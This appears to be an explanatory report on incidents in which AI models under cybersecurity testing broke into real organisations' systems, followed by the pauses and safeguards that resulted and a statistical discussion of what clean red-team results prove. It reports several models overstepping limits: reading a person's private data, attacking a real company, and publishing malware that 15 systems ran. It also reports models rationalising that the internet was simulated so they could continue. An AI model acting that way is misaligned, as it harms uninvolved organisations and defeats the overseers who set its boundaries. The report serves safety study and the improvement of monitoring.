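OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations. All three happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, the security firm that later measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while collecting records for METR.

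| Model | What it did to real systems | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a machine and read one person's private information | It had tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | No, although it recognized that the company was real |
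| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems ran | No; it reasoned that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Yes, after it concluded that the target was real |

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions. A penetration tester usually knows which company has agreed to the attack, but these instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

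Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, but it changed its assessment in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue.

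Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had seen and reported milder forms of the same behavior, but it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. When it built one afterward, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the new exercise is a simulation and the models' output identified it as one before they acted.

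On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

### What the companies paused and changed

Both companies interrupted work that they would normally have continued.

| Company | Paused | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, still on hold on August 26; in September, training, tests and tool use with its most powerful models | Stricter isolation, and monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
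| Anthropic | All hacking tests, from July 23; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, new tests before release, and rules for outside testers |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Some work took longer to restart because OpenAI kept many jobs involving Astra on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

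Anthropic has resumed hacking tests by outside organizations, which must now commit to its rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Testers should check that the sandbox is sealed before each test, confirm that the task has a solution, say which systems are off limits, and monitor the run as it happens. Anthropic also wants testers to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of stating that there is no access, which can turn out to be false.

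OpenAI expects staff who receive a very severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On September 20, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Either this alert didn't count as very severe or the new rule wasn't yet working well. Anthropic had a similar weakness in its checks on training tasks, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and more monitoring won't help much if people keep doing this.

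### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer makes *n* attempts to get a harmful reply, and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

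Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean attempts, the upper bound on *p* is about 3 in 10,000. If users then send a million similar requests a day, the clean result is compatible with up to 300 harmful replies a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean attempts.

Even this bound assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what users will later send. Red-teamers often repeat themselves. If the 10,000 attempts are variations on 50 ideas, and variations on the same idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the developer has closer to 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 6%, 200 times higher.

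Attackers break the assumption more thoroughly, because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards, and it works every time, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would miss it 99% of the time. The bound of 0.0003 would still be true of random prompts. But an attacker keeps searching, learns from each refusal, and reuses the prompt once he finds it. From then on he succeeds every time, and so does anyone he shares it with.

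A clean result also depends on where people looked and what they could recognize. Anthropic's first search of its records missed the fourth incident because it overlooked some of the runs with internet access. A second search covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, which is much stronger evidence. But an automated filter chose the 9.2 million records that Claude then reviewed, so the search could find an incident only if the filter selected it and Claude recognized it. Clean results on Anthropic's earlier hacking exercises, however many, could not have shown the limits of what Mythos 5 would do in a kind of exercise that nobody had tried. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports on red-teaming name the significant risks that testers knowingly left unexamined, so that readers can at least see where a clean result doesn't apply.
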